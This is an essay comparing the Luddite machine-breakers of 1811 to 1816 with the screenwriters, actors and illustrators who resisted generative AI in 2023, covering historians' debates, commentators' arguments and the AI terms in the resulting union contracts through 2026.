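# The Luddite framing of the 2023 Hollywood strikes and of artists' resistance to generative AI

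## The Luddites of 1811 to 1816 and the disputes over AI in 2023

In 2023 American screenwriters and actors went on strike, partly over generative AI, software trained on large collections of text, images or recordings to produce new material of the same kind. Illustrators sued the makers of image generators the same year. Supporters and critics compared the strikers and illustrators to the Luddites, the English textile workers who broke machines between 1811 and 1816 in disputes over wages, trade rules and the quality of work. Dictionaries define a Luddite as a person who opposes or fears new technology. The word is usually an insult, but some people used it as praise in 2023. Whether the comparison is a good one depends on what the first Luddites wanted, which historians have debated for more than seventy years.

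### Knitters, croppers and weavers

The Luddites belonged to three trades in three regions, and each trade had its own grievance. Frame-breaking began among the framework knitters, or stockingers, of Nottinghamshire, Leicestershire and Derbyshire, who made stockings on a hand-operated machine called a stocking frame. Knitters had used these frames for about two hundred years and did not want to get rid of them. *'Engines of Mischief'* (Randall, 2006) describes how merchants called hosiers gave out work to villagers at piece rates. Most knitters rented their frames and owed the rent even when they had no work.

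The use of wide frames to make cheap stockings called "cut-ups" angered the knitters. They had long made pantaloons on these frames without trouble. A wide frame produced a flat sheet of fabric, which could be cut up and sewn into stockings with a seam at the back. The work took little skill, so a hosier could give it to women or to apprentices with hardly any training, and the knitters thought the poor quality would ruin the trade's name. They also complained of falling rates, payment in goods instead of money, and "colts", workers who had not served the seven-year apprenticeship that the law required.

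In the West Riding of Yorkshire, the Luddites were mostly croppers, who finished woollen cloth by trimming the nap, its raised surface, with hand shears. The shears weighed forty or fifty pounds, according to *Writings of the Luddites* (Binfield, 2004), a collection of Luddite letters, songs and proclamations. Two machines threatened the croppers' work. The gig mill raised the nap, and the shearing frame cut it with much less skilled labour. In Lancashire and Cheshire, cotton weavers who worked at home faced the power loom, which by 1811 had finally become profitable for weaving coarse calico in factories.

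The Luddite protests took place while wages were falling and food prices were rising. Britain's economic war with Napoleon had led the United States to close its ports to British ships, which badly hurt the cotton and wool industries, and the harvests of 1810 and 1811 fell short of demand.

### What they tried first

Besides breaking machines, the workers invoked old laws. The croppers could cite a law from Edward VI's reign that banned the gig mill. The knitters had a charter from Charles II, which they read as allowing only stockings knitted in one piece and permitting the destruction of frames that made "spurious articles". The Luddites used legal phrases throughout their writings, and History Today's *Yorkshire's Luddites* takes this as a sign that they believed they were acting rightly, perhaps even lawfully.

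Parliament had failed to act on the knitters' petitions of 1778, and in 1809, after years of lobbying by manufacturers, it repealed the old rules on machinery and apprenticeship in the woollen trades. The historian Carl Griffin, in *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots*, describes mass petitioning by weavers, including one petition said to carry more than 130,000 signatures, and a meeting in Manchester where soldiers shot two weavers dead. The weavers won a 20 per cent pay rise by striking, but employers cut wages again when trade slackened in late 1810. The Victorian Web quotes Lord Liverpool, who became prime minister in 1812, as saying that Parliament "ought not to interfere, but should leave everything to find its own level".

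In Nottinghamshire, bargaining and frame-breaking went on at the same time. Early in 1811 knitters entered workshops and removed the jack-wires, small parts that the frames needed to run. By Griffin's account, they left the wires in churches as security for the hosiers' good behaviour. On 11 March, after a demonstration in Nottingham, a crowd smashed fifty or sixty frames in the village of Arnold. Two weeks later the hosiers met and recommended a return to the old prices for properly made work. The agreement lasted the summer. After it failed, letters signed "Ned Ludd" began to arrive, and in November attackers forced their way into the house of a hosier named Hollingworth and destroyed the wide frames but left the ordinary ones alone. Some silk hosiers then raised their rates by sixpence a pair. The knitters thanked these firms by name in a public notice, which also let readers infer whose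 frames were now safe.

Hobsbawm (1952), in *The machine breakers*, called such attacks "collective bargaining by riot". He reasoned that knitters were scattered over many villages, had no strike fund, and worked on frames they did not own, so stopping work alone would have put little pressure on a hosier who could hire others. A broken frame guaranteed a stoppage, and the fear of another kept employers careful. The knitters' large petition to Parliament came only afterwards, in the spring of 1812, when their committee collected over 10,000 signatures in a few days for a bill to regulate the trade. The House of Lords rejected the bill in July.

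The Yorkshire croppers had less bargaining power because Parliament had already decided against them. From February 1812, disciplined bands with blackened faces broke shearing frames around Huddersfield, and by early April most of the small master dressers had either lost their frames or taken them down. The bands had less success against the large mills. On 12 April, William Cartwright and a party of soldiers beat off an attack on his fortified mill at Rawfolds, and two of the attackers died of their wounds. Some croppers then murdered the mill owner William Horsfall, shooting him on his way home from market. In Lancashire, machine-breaking mixed with food riots and radical politics, and on 24 April a crowd burned down a mill at Westhoughton that held about 170 steam looms.

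### Troops, a capital statute and the gallows

The government responded by sending so many soldiers that contemporaries were startled. Hobsbawm puts the force at 12,000, more than Wellington took to the Peninsula in 1808. Randall cites an estimate of perhaps 35,000, including local militias. Magistrates ran spies, raided houses at night and probably tortured suspects.

In March 1812 Parliament also made it a capital crime to break stocking or lace frames. Lord Byron attacked the bill in his first speech in the Lords. The older penalty was up to fourteen years' transportation, or forced removal to a penal colony. The new law did little to help prosecutors. Nottingham's town clerk had warned ministers that his informants would stop talking if their evidence could hang a man. The first Nottinghamshire cases dated from before the act, so the court tried them under the old law and transported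 five men.

The mass hangings took place in Yorkshire, outside the knitting trade that the act covered. At York in January 1813, the authorities hanged three men for Horsfall's murder and, a week later, fourteen more for the attack on Cartwright's mill and related offences. The National Archives' *The proclamation of Ned Ludd* records that the authorities transported others. At Lancaster, dozens of accused men went free.

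Force helped end the movement, but Binfield also gives weight to the lifting of the trade restrictions, cheaper food and some concessions on wages and the use of machines. Frame-breaking resumed in the Midlands in 1814 and 1816. The workers' gains were uneven. Knitters won several price agreements that employers later broke. In Yorkshire, small masters did not dare to reinstall their shearing frames, but the big mills kept theirs running. The Lancashire weavers put one or two factories out of action but won no general limit on power looms. Britain had about 250,000 handloom weavers around 1800 and 7,000 sixty years later, according to National Geographic's *Before AI skeptics, Luddites raged against the machine … literally*.

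### Did they oppose machines?

Hobsbawm rejected the view, still common among historians in 1952, that Luddism was a pointless frenzy. He distinguished two kinds of machine-breaking. In the first, which he thought included the whole Midlands movement, workers broke machines, old or new, to put pressure on an employer. In the second, workers did resent a new labour-saving device, but he argued that they were concerned about employment and their customary standard of life and did not object to technical progress as such. His best evidence is that workers opposed machines and methods selectively. Lancashire rioters of 1778 to 1780 spared spinning machines small enough for a cottage and destroyed the larger ones that only a factory could use. Coal miners, who were as riotous as anybody, accepted new methods that did not affect the coal-cutter's position.

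In *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963), E. P. Thompson set out to rescue the Luddite cropper and others like him from "the enormous condescension of posterity". He conceded that their hostility to the new industry "may have been backward-looking", but argued that people living through a crisis cannot be judged by how things turned out later. In his account, Luddism arose just as Parliament was dismantling the laws that had protected these trades and imposing free markets on people who did not want them.

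Binfield makes the revisionist case most bluntly, arguing that the Luddites were not "universally technophobes" and that machines were only the most accessible target for anger with larger causes. He points out that the attacks stopped when food prices and trade improved, even though the machines remained. Brian Merchant, a journalist whose history of the Luddites, *Blood in the Machine*, appeared in 2023, applies the argument to the present. He told National Geographic that the Luddite movement was "a tactical rebellion against the way elites are using" technology to ruin people's lives.

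Not everybody accepts this. The economic historian Robert Skidelsky, writing for Project Syndicate (2014), argued that the Luddites were victims of a temporary squeeze on wages and food but "blamed their misfortune on the machines themselves". Randall, who rejects the popular caricature, still identifies resistance to labour-saving technology as the one feature that all three regions shared. He writes that the conflict in Yorkshire was much more directly one of "man versus machine".

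Some of this disagreement goes away if we separate whether the Luddites hated technology in general from whether they wanted certain machines gone altogether. Hardly any historian of the Luddites thinks they hated technology in general, since they worked with complicated machines every day. Whether they wanted certain machines gone varies by region. In Nottinghamshire, a local newspaper explained late in 1811 that the attackers objected to the shoddy goods made on the frames, not to the frames being new, so the distinction between a machine and its misuse fits well there. It fits the croppers badly, because no rule about price or quality would have saved their trade once shearing frames became general, and they wanted the frames gone. Randall describes a master dresser in Honley who had already dismantled his new frame out of fear. The croppers smashed it anyway and left his other shears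 undamaged, though in several other raids they destroyed shears as well. Someone wrote to a Stockport manufacturer threatening to destroy the steam looms "Let Who Will be the Owners", which is hard to read as a complaint about management. Merchant's description also omits that Nottinghamshire men sometimes broke frames because women were working them.

### How the name became an insult

Ned Ludd was probably never a real person. In the knitters' story, he was a clumsy apprentice who flattened the frame with a hammer when his master ordered him to "square his needles". Binfield told NPR's *Get with the times* (2026) that "Luddite" was either the machine-breakers' name for themselves or a term of praise among them, and that the authorities then took it over. The word was not at first a general term of contempt. Nottingham's town clerk lamented that almost everyone in the knitting trade was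 on the Luddites' side.

Merchant blames the state for the change. He says that the government wanted the Luddites to look foolish and had influence over much of the press, and that the Luddites lost. Randall attributes the picture of blind hostility to machines mainly to Victorians who took pride in industrial progress. Neither explanation quite accounts for the return of the word itself, which had largely dropped out of use by the mid-1800s, according to the encyclopedia entry *Luddites and Luddism*. The entry credits its return to the novelist and scientist C. P. Snow, whose 1959 lecture on the "two cultures" of science and literature declared that literary intellectuals "are natural Luddites", in a passage now titled *Intellectuals as natural Luddites*. But the Washington Post had run the headline "King Ludd: 1947 Model" twelve years earlier. The caricature was probably Victorian, with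 the old name attached to it by twentieth-century writers.

Historians mostly dislike the modern use of "Luddite". Katrina Navickas and Emma Griffin both called it wrong in the BBC's *Are you a Luddite?*, and Binfield objects to any use of the word outside its own period, which would include both the admiring and the mocking uses of 2023. By then, critics of technology had been calling themselves "neo-Luddites" for decades.

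### The disputes of 2022 and 2023

The dispute over AI began with image generators. OpenAI announced DALL·E 2 in April 2022, Midjourney opened to the public in July, and Stability AI released Stable Diffusion in August. With these tools, anyone could type a description and get a finished illustration in under a minute.

An image generator learns from pictures paired with captions, usually gathered from the web. Stable Diffusion's training collections contained billions of these pairs. In training, a program adds random noise to a picture, and the model uses the caption to help predict what was added. The program then adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to reduce its error. After many rounds, the model can start with only noise and remove it step by step to produce a new image that matches a user's description. Because many of the captions contain artists' names, a user can ask for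 a picture in a named artist's style, which researchers call style mimicry.

ChatGPT followed on 30 November 2022. Its model was trained in a similar way on text, by repeatedly predicting the next word, and could write a passable synopsis or a page of dialogue on request.

On 13 January 2023 three artists, Sarah Andersen, Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz, sued Stability AI, Midjourney and the art-sharing site DeviantArt in a federal court in California. Illustrators feared that companies had used their pictures without asking or paying to build a product that competed with them, and that clients would settle for its imitations.

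The Writers Guild of America (WGA), which represents about 11,500 film and television writers, was on strike from 2 May to 27 September 2023. Every three years or so, the union negotiates a contract called the Minimum Basic Agreement (MBA) with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which bargains for the big studios and streaming companies as a group. Pay from streaming and the size of writing staffs mattered at least as much as AI in the 2023 dispute. Writers feared that a studio would have a chatbot produce a rough script and treat it as source material, meaning existing work that a writer is hired to adapt. The studio would then pay a writer less, with a lesser credit, to make the script usable.

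SAG-AFTRA, the union of screen actors and broadcast performers, has about 160,000 members and negotiates its own contract with the same alliance. Its members struck from 14 July to 9 November, and for part of that time both unions were on strike together, for the first time since 1960. Actors feared that a studio could scan a performer once, pay for one day's work, and keep using the digital replica, a computer-made copy of the person's voice or likeness, without further consent or pay. Extras had the most reason to worry, because it matters less which particular people appear in a crowd scene.

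Writers and actors could halt production across much of an industry because nearly all the large employers bargained together through the AMPTP. Most illustrators could not do this because they work freelance for many clients, with no union contract and no equivalent of the AMPTP to strike against. In that respect, they resembled the scattered village knitters more than the screenwriters did.

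## Were they Luddites? Praise, reproach and refusal of the name

Several commentators called the striking Hollywood writers Luddites in May 2023 and meant it as support. Crikey, an Australian news site, called the walkout "a very modern Luddite moment", in which skilled craftspeople were defending the human part of their work. MediaPost's trade-press column *Yes, Hollywood Writers Are Luddites* added in its headline that this was a good thing. An Atlantic article, excerpted in History News Network's *Hollywood Strikers Carry the Legacy of Ned Ludd*, conceded that the demand to limit AI was "distinctly Luddite" but argued that the Luddites had good reasons. Merchant, a technology columnist at the Los Angeles Times in 2023, makes the fullest case for the name.

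### Merchant's argument

Merchant's May 2023 column in the Los Angeles Times, *Your boss wants AI to replace you*, sets out the argument he later attached to the name Luddite, though it does not use the word. He starts from what an employer can do with a machine, whether or not the machine is any good. Matt Nicholas, a 30-year-old writer on the picket line at 20th Century Studios, told him that executives were already talking about the scheme the union feared, in which writers would redo a chatbot's script, "however shoddy" in Merchant's phrase, at the lower rate for rewrites. Many writers also expected repairing the chatbot's draft to take longer than starting afresh. A studio could therefore save money by classing the work as a rewrite, even if the chatbot did not reduce the work.

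*A Luddite’s Guide to the AI Economy* (Bateman and Merchant, 2026), a podcast hosted by Jon Bateman for the Carnegie Endowment, describes the same mechanism in other trades. Merchant said that employers now give many translators machine output to check and pay them less, arguing that checking takes less skill. Illustrators have lost the unglamorous jobs that paid their rent, such as pictures for internal presentations, where a client will accept something 60 or 70 per cent as good. Employers can gain even from software that nobody uses, because workers who know it is available are less likely to ask for a raise or try to organise.

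Ortiz, one of the artists suing the makers of image generators, described much the same thing in a 2024 interview with Disconnect, a technology publication. She designs characters and settings for films and charges by the hour. On three productions, she said, the director saw her six or seven pictures beside a hundred from a generator, and her hours shrank whether or not anyone chose the generated pictures. She also said production houses had asked veteran artists to paint over a Midjourney image for half their usual pay.

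These accounts show that the mechanism exists, but not how common it is. Merchant has gathered hundreds of stories by asking his newsletter readers to send them in, and he admits that the sample is "a little bit self selecting". He also thinks some companies blame AI for layoffs they wanted anyway. That fits his argument, but it makes the software's own effect on employment harder to measure.

Merchant reads the wide frame in the same way. He told Bateman that it was a crude variation on a machine knitters already used, and that it mattered because hosiers could use it to get round the trade's rules on training and quality. He compares it to Uber, whose critics say its real innovation was avoiding taxi regulations.

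Nearly every new machine gives employers some leverage, though, so anyone making this argument needs a way to tell which ones to oppose. Merchant offered a test in *The New Luddites Aren't Backing Down*, published in the Atlantic in February 2024, where he called himself a Luddite. The test, taken from a threatening letter of the original movement, is whether a technology is "hurtful to commonality", meaning that many people suffer so that a few can benefit. By 2026 he was putting more weight on who decides. He accepted that AI was useful for writing code and for ordering ramen in Japan, and told Bateman that the outcome depends on how much democratic say workers have over the technology. He told NPR that "the real Luddites are anti-technology being used to exploit people."

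Other admirers of the Luddites disagree about whether people should engage with AI. In *As AI Breathes Down Our Necks, It's Time for a Luddite Renaissance*, a 2026 article in The Nation, Nichols quotes the actor and documentary maker Alex Winter, who told readers to become "genuinely and deeply involved" with AI and other technology and so "become a Luddite". The illustrator Molly Crabapple, who helped organise an open letter against AI illustration, also defends the name, saying that bosses "concocted" the picture of the Luddite as a stupid worker who smashes machines. But she told Merchant in 2023 that the major image generators had "zero place in any newsroom" and that people should shun them.

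### The reproach and its economic case

Few named critics called the strikers or the illustrators Luddites, though the novelist Stephen King came close. Scientific American's *What the Luddites Can Teach Us about AI* cites an article he wrote in the Atlantic after news that a language model had trained on his books. King said he would not forbid such training, and that anyone who did might as well be a Luddite "hammering a steam loom to pieces". He meant that resistance is futile, which is a milder criticism than calling it ignorant.

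The clearest insults came later and had other targets. NPR reported that David Friedberg, a technology investor and White House adviser, called the fear that AI would destroy jobs "a Luddite idea" on a podcast in 2026. Nichols records that a commentator at the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, accused Senator Bernie Sanders of "Luddite legerdemain" over a report on job losses. When Sanders later called for a halt to new data centres, a Washington Post editorial said the plan "would make the Luddites look good".

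The critics who wrote at length about the strikes mostly argued about economics and did not use the word "Luddite". Higgins, in *Hollywood Unions Are Getting A Bitter Dose Of Reality*, came closest to its dictionary sense, calling the strike a "reactionary, rear-guard effort" against technology. Techdirt's *The Writers’ Strike Makes Sense; Their Demands About AI, However, Do Not* was friendlier to the union and made a better case. It supported the demands on pay and streaming but compared the demands on AI to banning aeroplanes because people liked road trips. The union had asked that AI not write or rewrite scripts or serve as source material, and that nobody train AI on its members' work.

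Techdirt wrote that screenwriters spend two to twelve weeks working out a synopsis, a cast of characters and a list of turning points before they write a screenplay. It argued that ChatGPT could do all of this in three minutes, so a writer could try ten ideas in the time that one used to take, and audiences would get better stories sooner. In its view, a union that blocks such a tool protects its members at the public's expense. The article cited the British print unions, which struck for a year from 1986 against computers that let journalists typeset their own stories, and lost. It concluded that if AI can do a writer's job better, the writer should lose the job. Jonathan Nicastro of National Review took the same view of his own profession. In a line quoted in National Review's *The Conservative Case for the Actor’s Guild*, he wrote that if AI could produce more entertaining work faster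 and for less money, "it should substitute us".

Two other commentators argued that limits on AI would hurt the people they were meant to protect. The Spectator's *Hollywood writers will lose their war on AI* (2023) sympathised with the screenwriters over pay but warned that foreign studios would use AI and take Hollywood's business. In *Strict curbs on artificial intelligence would hurt striking writers and actors*, the economist Peter Morici expected the competition to come from inside the United States. He pointed out that Disney, Comcast and Paramount had together lost $8.4 billion in 2022 as they rushed into streaming. With so little money to share, he thought, only a large rise in productivity could help, and AI might let one or two writers do the work of four or eight. If the unions won strict limits, new services would hire non-union talent and take the audience, much as Tesla had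 taken sales from Ford and General Motors.

Techdirt's readers replied at once. One pointed out that studios already hired half a dozen writers for four weeks, took their ideas and left a single showrunner to turn them into scripts. This reader argued that AI would cut the four weeks to two, so writers needed rules about it all the more. Another suggested that a studio should pay one writer who used AI to produce fifty pitches what it would have paid five writers for ten each, which would allow the use of AI while sharing the gain with the writer. Acemoglu, Johnson and Lentsch (2023) made a similar economic argument in *The Hollywood Writers’ AI Fight Is Everyone’s Fight*, using the example of early twentieth-century manufacturing to argue that new machines bring shared prosperity only if they create new tasks and workers have bargaining power.

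Bateman suggested to Merchant that the real conflict is perhaps between workers and consumers, who like cheap translation and prefer Uber to taxis. Merchant replied that AI does no harm where it opens a new market, such as translation for tourists who would never have hired an interpreter to order lunch. He said he did not have the answer for cases where AI displaces people who already do the work, but added that investors' money hides the real cost of AI, as it hid the real cost of Uber rides for years. He also conceded that Britain might have produced less cloth if the Luddites had got worker-run workshops in place of factories.

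That cost is real, and praise of the Luddites usually omits it. The economic case also has a gap, because it assumes savings on scripts would reach the public. Morici's figures suggest much of the money would have gone first to cover the studios' losses. The print strike shows that a union can fail to keep a machine out, which is different from failing to bargain over who gains from it. Morici's warning about non-union rivals is harder to answer, because a contract binds only the companies that sign it.

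The charge of protecting incumbents fits the knitters, who wanted to keep untrained "colts" out of the trade, but it fits the illustrators less well. Ortiz says beginners suffer first when clients turn to AI generators, because students lose internships and the small jobs that used to start a career.

### Artists who refused the name

Williams, in *AI and Artists’ IP*, quotes the best-known jibe at the illustrators, that people who fight advances in technology are "like whittlers mad at power tools". It comes from a website that technology enthusiasts built in response to the artists' lawsuit. The comparison holds only if an image generator is a tool that illustrators themselves would use to do the same job faster. The illustrator Steven Zapata denied this in a video essay. "It's ridiculous to call someone like me a luddite," he said. He said he had enjoyed learning every new tool of his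 career, and could "just tell what is a tool and what is a replacement".

In written answers to senators, Ortiz (2023) offered a way to draw Zapata's line. When she paints in oils, she makes all the creative decisions herself. A person who types a prompt makes "only a tiny fraction" of them, and the software makes most of the rest. By that standard, a generator stops being a tool once the user stops deciding how the picture looks. This is a matter of degree, so an artist who uses a generator for rough ideas and repaints everything would be hard to place.

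Matthew Butterick, a typographer and lawyer who represents the artists in their lawsuit, refused the label for a different reason. In *Will AI obliterate the rule of law*, he called it "bonkers" to deride professional artists as Luddites when most of them work with digital tools. He uses four programming languages to run his font business and would welcome ethical, legal AI tools. His objection is that the companies broke the law to build their products. He says the loss of certain jobs is not his core complaint, because that happens in every wave of technological change.

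Zapata and Butterick both reject the word "Luddite" in its dictionary sense, but only Butterick's position is far from that of the historical Luddites. Like Zapata, the Luddites cared most about losing their livelihoods. The blog post *Luddites and AI Art* (2023) made this point in reply to Zapata's video. It largely agreed with him about AI but argued that he had the Luddites wrong, since they too were skilled people who understood the machines they supposedly feared. Sanders, who answered his critics with "I am not a Luddite", also used the word in their sense.

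Some writers count Ortiz among the new Luddites, but no statement has surfaced in which she accepts or rejects the name. The word does not come up in her long interview with Disconnect, where she talks about consent, credit and payment.

Supporters of the screenwriters often said that the union did not object to AI as such. Understanding AI's *Hollywood writers strike to keep AI out of their industry* distinguished between scripts written by AI and scripts written with it, and predicted that writers would one day ask a model for five or ten first drafts and refine the best. A reader's comment there quotes the screenwriter John August, who told Vox that the writers did not regard AI text as source material, "any more than a Wikipedia article is source material". For August the argument was about credit and pay. But the union's leaders sometimes spoke differently in public. Goethe-Institut's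 *Writers Take on AI in Hollywood* describes how they built their rhetoric around the old film plot of "Man versus Machine", which invited the Luddite label that their supporters were trying to rebut.

### Aim, means, law and quality

Merchant's comparison depends on the claim that both groups wanted to control how employers used a machine, not to abolish it. The writers' opening demands count against this. The Spectator fairly read them as "a flat no", since they left studios almost no way to use AI in a script. But unions open by asking for more than they expect to get. The studios had offered only a yearly meeting to discuss technology, and the contract the writers accepted in September did not ban AI. The writers' final position was close to that of the Nottinghamshire knitters, who left a frame alone if its owner paid the agreed price for proper work.

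Crabapple told Merchant that there was "no ethical way" to use the major image generators. That puts her closer to the croppers, who by 1812 wanted the shearing frames gone. Even the croppers had been willing to bargain at first, and MediaPost notes that they suggested taxing cloth to support people whom the machines put out of work. Ortiz falls somewhere between Crabapple and the screenwriters. She told Disconnect that regulators should order companies to destroy their existing models, because what a model has learned cannot be removed. She said regulators should then allow new models that use public-domain work or the work of artists who have agreed and been properly paid.

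Unlike the Luddites, the writers and actors broke nothing. They picketed the studios, and the illustrators hired lawyers. Merchant responds that collective bargaining was illegal in the Luddites' time, and that some former Luddites later helped to overturn the ban. Hobsbawm's account supports him, because it treats frame-breaking as a way to stop work when an ordinary strike would have failed. A legal strike serves the same purpose. But the comparison flatters the strikers, who risked months of income, whereas a cropper risked hanging. It also flatters the Luddites, since admiring versions of the story tend to leave out that the croppers shot a mill owner.

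The Luddites believed that their employers were breaking the law, and they wanted the law enforced. The Atlantic article saw a parallel in streaming, where studios paid writers less by treating streamed shows as different from broadcast ones, much as Uber claimed not to be a taxi company. The parallel is weak because the writers wanted new terms rather than enforcement of existing ones. Crikey notes that the 2007–08 strike had extended union contracts to streaming, so the writers were working under a poor deal that their union had accepted. In 2023 they used their legal right to strike for a better deal, including a new rule about AI.

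The illustrators' position is much closer to the Luddites', because the illustrators say copyright law already forbids what the AI companies did. The companies answer that it was fair use, which under US copyright law permits some copying without the owner's consent. The courts had not yet settled the question when Ortiz (2023) testified to the Senate that July. The knitters learned in 1812 that Parliament would not enforce their reading of the law.

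Like the Luddites, the strikers complained that machines produced worse work. The headline of Coyle (2023), *A.I. is one of the main reasons that Hollywood writers are on strike*, quotes a protest that people were using AI "to create mediocrity". The Spectator found this complaint inconsistent, because writers who were sure that a machine could never write well had little reason to keep it out. It also doubted that software that learns from existing writing must produce only pastiche, since James Joyce learned to write by reading other people's books.

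Merchant's argument answers the charge of inconsistency, since even a bad script can turn a writer into a lower-paid rewriter. Ortiz makes the same argument about pictures. She told Disconnect that "people would win" if buyers judged by quality, but that they judge by cost. It is harder to answer the doubt about whether AI writing must be bad in the first place. A stocking cut from a flat sheet needs a seam that gives way however good the frame is, but nothing comparable guarantees that a model's writing will be poor. Understanding AI judged in 2023 that a model would soon write a passable script but would struggle to write one good enough to sell. That judgement was about the software of the time, so complaints that rest on it weaken as the software improves. Nicholas's complaint about rewrite pay does not depend on how good the draft is.

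## What the writers' and actors' strikes won

Before the screenwriters went on strike in May 2023, the studios rejected their demands to keep AI out of scriptwriting and to ban training AI on members' work. According to the WGA (2023), the AMPTP, which bargains for the studios, countered only with an offer of annual meetings to discuss technology.

Two days into the strike, the AMPTP (2023) defended this position, saying that AI raised hard legal questions that needed more discussion. It added that the existing contract already defined a writer as a person, so AI-generated text was not eligible for a writing credit. But writers were more worried about rewrite fees than about whether AI could be credited.

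Brookings' *Hollywood writers went on strike to protect their livelihoods from generative AI* (2024) explains that US labour law treats the choice of technology as management's business, so the AMPTP, the studios' bargaining group, could refuse to bargain over AI. The refusal seems to have backfired. AI was not among the writers' union's priorities at the end of 2022, and union leaders at first saw no immediate danger. When the studios would not discuss AI, members suspected that the studios had plans for it, and several executives later admitted that refusing may have been a mistake.

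### The AI clauses in the writers' contract

The September 2023 deal added Article 72, on generative AI, to the writers' contract, the MBA (WGA, 2023). The companies agreed that AI is not a writer and that its output is not "literary material", the contract's term for writers' work. AI therefore cannot receive a writing credit, but Article 72 does not stop a studio from filming a script that no human wrote. Copyright is a bigger obstacle, because US law protects only human work and a studio might be unable to stop others from copying an AI script. For television, the contract also requires at least three writers for a season of up to six episodes, rising to six writers for thirteen or more episodes, unless one person writes the whole season.

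The clause on AI drafts addresses the writers' main fear. If a studio gives a writer unpublished AI text as the basis for a script, the text does not count as "assigned material" in setting the writer's pay or as source material in deciding credit. It also cannot disqualify the writer from "separated rights", such as payment for sequels, which normally go to the writer of an original script. A studio might be able to get round this by publishing an AI story first and then hiring somebody to adapt it, as with a novel. The companies promised not to publish AI text "for the purposes of evading this provision", but the union would have to prove that evasion was the purpose.

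A studio must tell a writer when the material it hands over came from AI. It need not tell the audience.

A studio may not require a writer to use a program such as ChatGPT to produce script material, though it may insist on software that checks for plagiarism. A writer who wants to use AI needs the studio's consent and must follow its policies, so Brookings is only half right to describe the use of AI as up to the writers. If the studio consents, the script counts as the writer's own work at full pay, so a screenwriter on a flat fee who finishes sooner is paid the same. Few writers seemed eager to use AI in 2023. "Every writer I know loathes it," one told LAist in *Writers say AI terms in WGA deal set guardrails for the industry*.

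The union did not win a ban on training AI with its members' scripts. Both sides reserved their legal rights, which left the WGA and some of its members free to argue later that such training infringes those rights. The agreement also replaced the yearly meeting with meetings at least twice a year, if the union asks for them, where each company must discuss how it uses AI and intends to use it.

### What a studio must pay for fixing an AI draft

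Suppose a studio generates a complete screenplay and hires one writer to rewrite it. The minimum fee depends on what the AI draft counts as. These are the rates in the WGA's *Schedule of Minimums* (2026) for the year from May 2026:

| Type of work | Film costing $5 million or more | Cheaper film |
|---|---|---|
| Original screenplay | $126,899 | $61,990 |
| Screenplay based on assigned material | $103,822 | $50,448 |
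| "Page-one" rewrite, replacing nearly everything | $57,500 | $31,500 |
| Ordinary rewrite | $46,152 | $30,273 |

If the AI draft counted as an existing screenplay, the studio could pay the writer $46,152 on the more expensive film. An example in Article 72 covers almost exactly this case and requires the studio to pay the basic screenplay minimum plus a supplement for writing without assigned material. The AMPTP's *2026 WGA Basic Agreement Wage Rate Tables* (2026) lists these at $103,822 and $23,077, which add up to the full price of an original screenplay. The rule therefore raises the writer's minimum pay by $80,747, or by $31,717 on a cheaper film. This increase comes from the wording on assigned material. The wording on source material protects the writer's credit, which also affects income because only credited writers receive residuals, the payments for reuse of a film.

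Brookings argues that this removes the incentive to use AI merely to cut labour costs, since a studio saves nothing on the first writer's minimum by starting with an AI draft. That is true for a film writer on minimum pay, but less clearly so for a screenwriter who usually earns $400,000, because a studio can still offer $200,000 on the ground that a draft exists. Any second writer also gets only the rewrite minimum, as on other films.

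The protection is weaker in television, where studios pay staff writers by the week. Once a studio orders a series, the contract guarantees the minimum staff 20 weeks or the length of the writers' room, whichever is shorter. If AI drafts let a room finish in 12 weeks, the writers lose eight weeks' pay without the studio breaking any rule.

### The actors' contracts

SAG-AFTRA reached its own deal in November 2023, with AI terms based on consent. A producer who wanted to scan an actor and make a digital replica had to describe the intended use and get the actor's agreement. The producer then had to pay for the days the actor would have worked in person. Producers could not count replicas of extras towards the number of human extras the contract required. For a replica made outside the production, such as one the actor already owned, the contract required consent but set no minimum fee.

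The consent rules had important exceptions. Without the actor's further consent, producers could digitally alter a performance if the result stayed within what was "scripted, performed and/or recorded", and could use a replica to dub the actor into another language. They could also use a synthetic performer, a computer-made character that looks like a human actor but copies no identifiable one, if they notified the union and bargained over it.

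Some members thought this gave away too much. Justine Bateman, an actor and director who had advised the union on AI, objected that the contract allowed synthetic performers at all. Others doubted that consent meant much for an unknown actor who could lose the job by refusing a scan. Members ratified the contract by 78.33 per cent to 21.67 per cent, on a turnout of 38.15 per cent (SAG-AFTRA, 2023). The writers had approved theirs by 99 per cent. Support was probably lower among the actors because they had only a right to negotiate over synthetic performers, while the writers had a fixed price for AI drafts.

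Video game performers work under a separate SAG-AFTRA contract, and they went on strike in July 2024 almost entirely over AI. One dispute was over whether the AI protections would cover performers who supply only a character's movements. The union suspended the strike in June 2025, and members ratified a new contract the next month with about 95 per cent in favour. The contract requires consent and disclosure for digital replicas and lets performers withdraw consent to new uses of their replicas during a strike.

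### The 2026 contracts

Both unions settled again in spring 2026, this time without a strike. The writers' contract runs to 1 May 2030. According to the WGA's summary, it keeps all the 2023 AI terms and adds one about training. A company that licenses members' scripts, or the films and series based on them, to train a commercial AI system must notify the union in writing. The union can then ask to discuss the licence, including any payment to writers. The union, which had asked for a ban on such training in 2023, cannot veto the licence or insist on payment.

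Health insurance dominated these talks. The union secured a projected $321 million or more in extra contributions to a strained health fund, and in return accepted new premiums and stricter eligibility rules. Members approved the deal by 4,282 votes to 456 (WGA, 2026). In 2023 the vote was 8,435 to 90.

The actors gained more on AI. The union's own summary, excerpted in the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026), closes several of the gaps in the 2023 terms:

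- Producers can now build a replica from ordinary film footage without a scan, and the contract gives these replicas the same protection as scanned ones.
- "Scripted" refers only to a script that the actor received by the last day of performing the scene, so a producer cannot rewrite the scene afterwards and call the change an alteration.
- An outside replica earns at least the day performer's minimum, and residuals where a live performance would.
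- Dubbing with a replica requires consent on films and series that start shooting from July 2027.
- Producers may not use a replica during a strike if its use needs consent and the actor could refuse to work.

Producers must also have a business reason for asking to scan somebody, though they don't have to give it unprompted. This only slightly addresses the complaint about unknown actors, who can still lose a part by refusing to be scanned.

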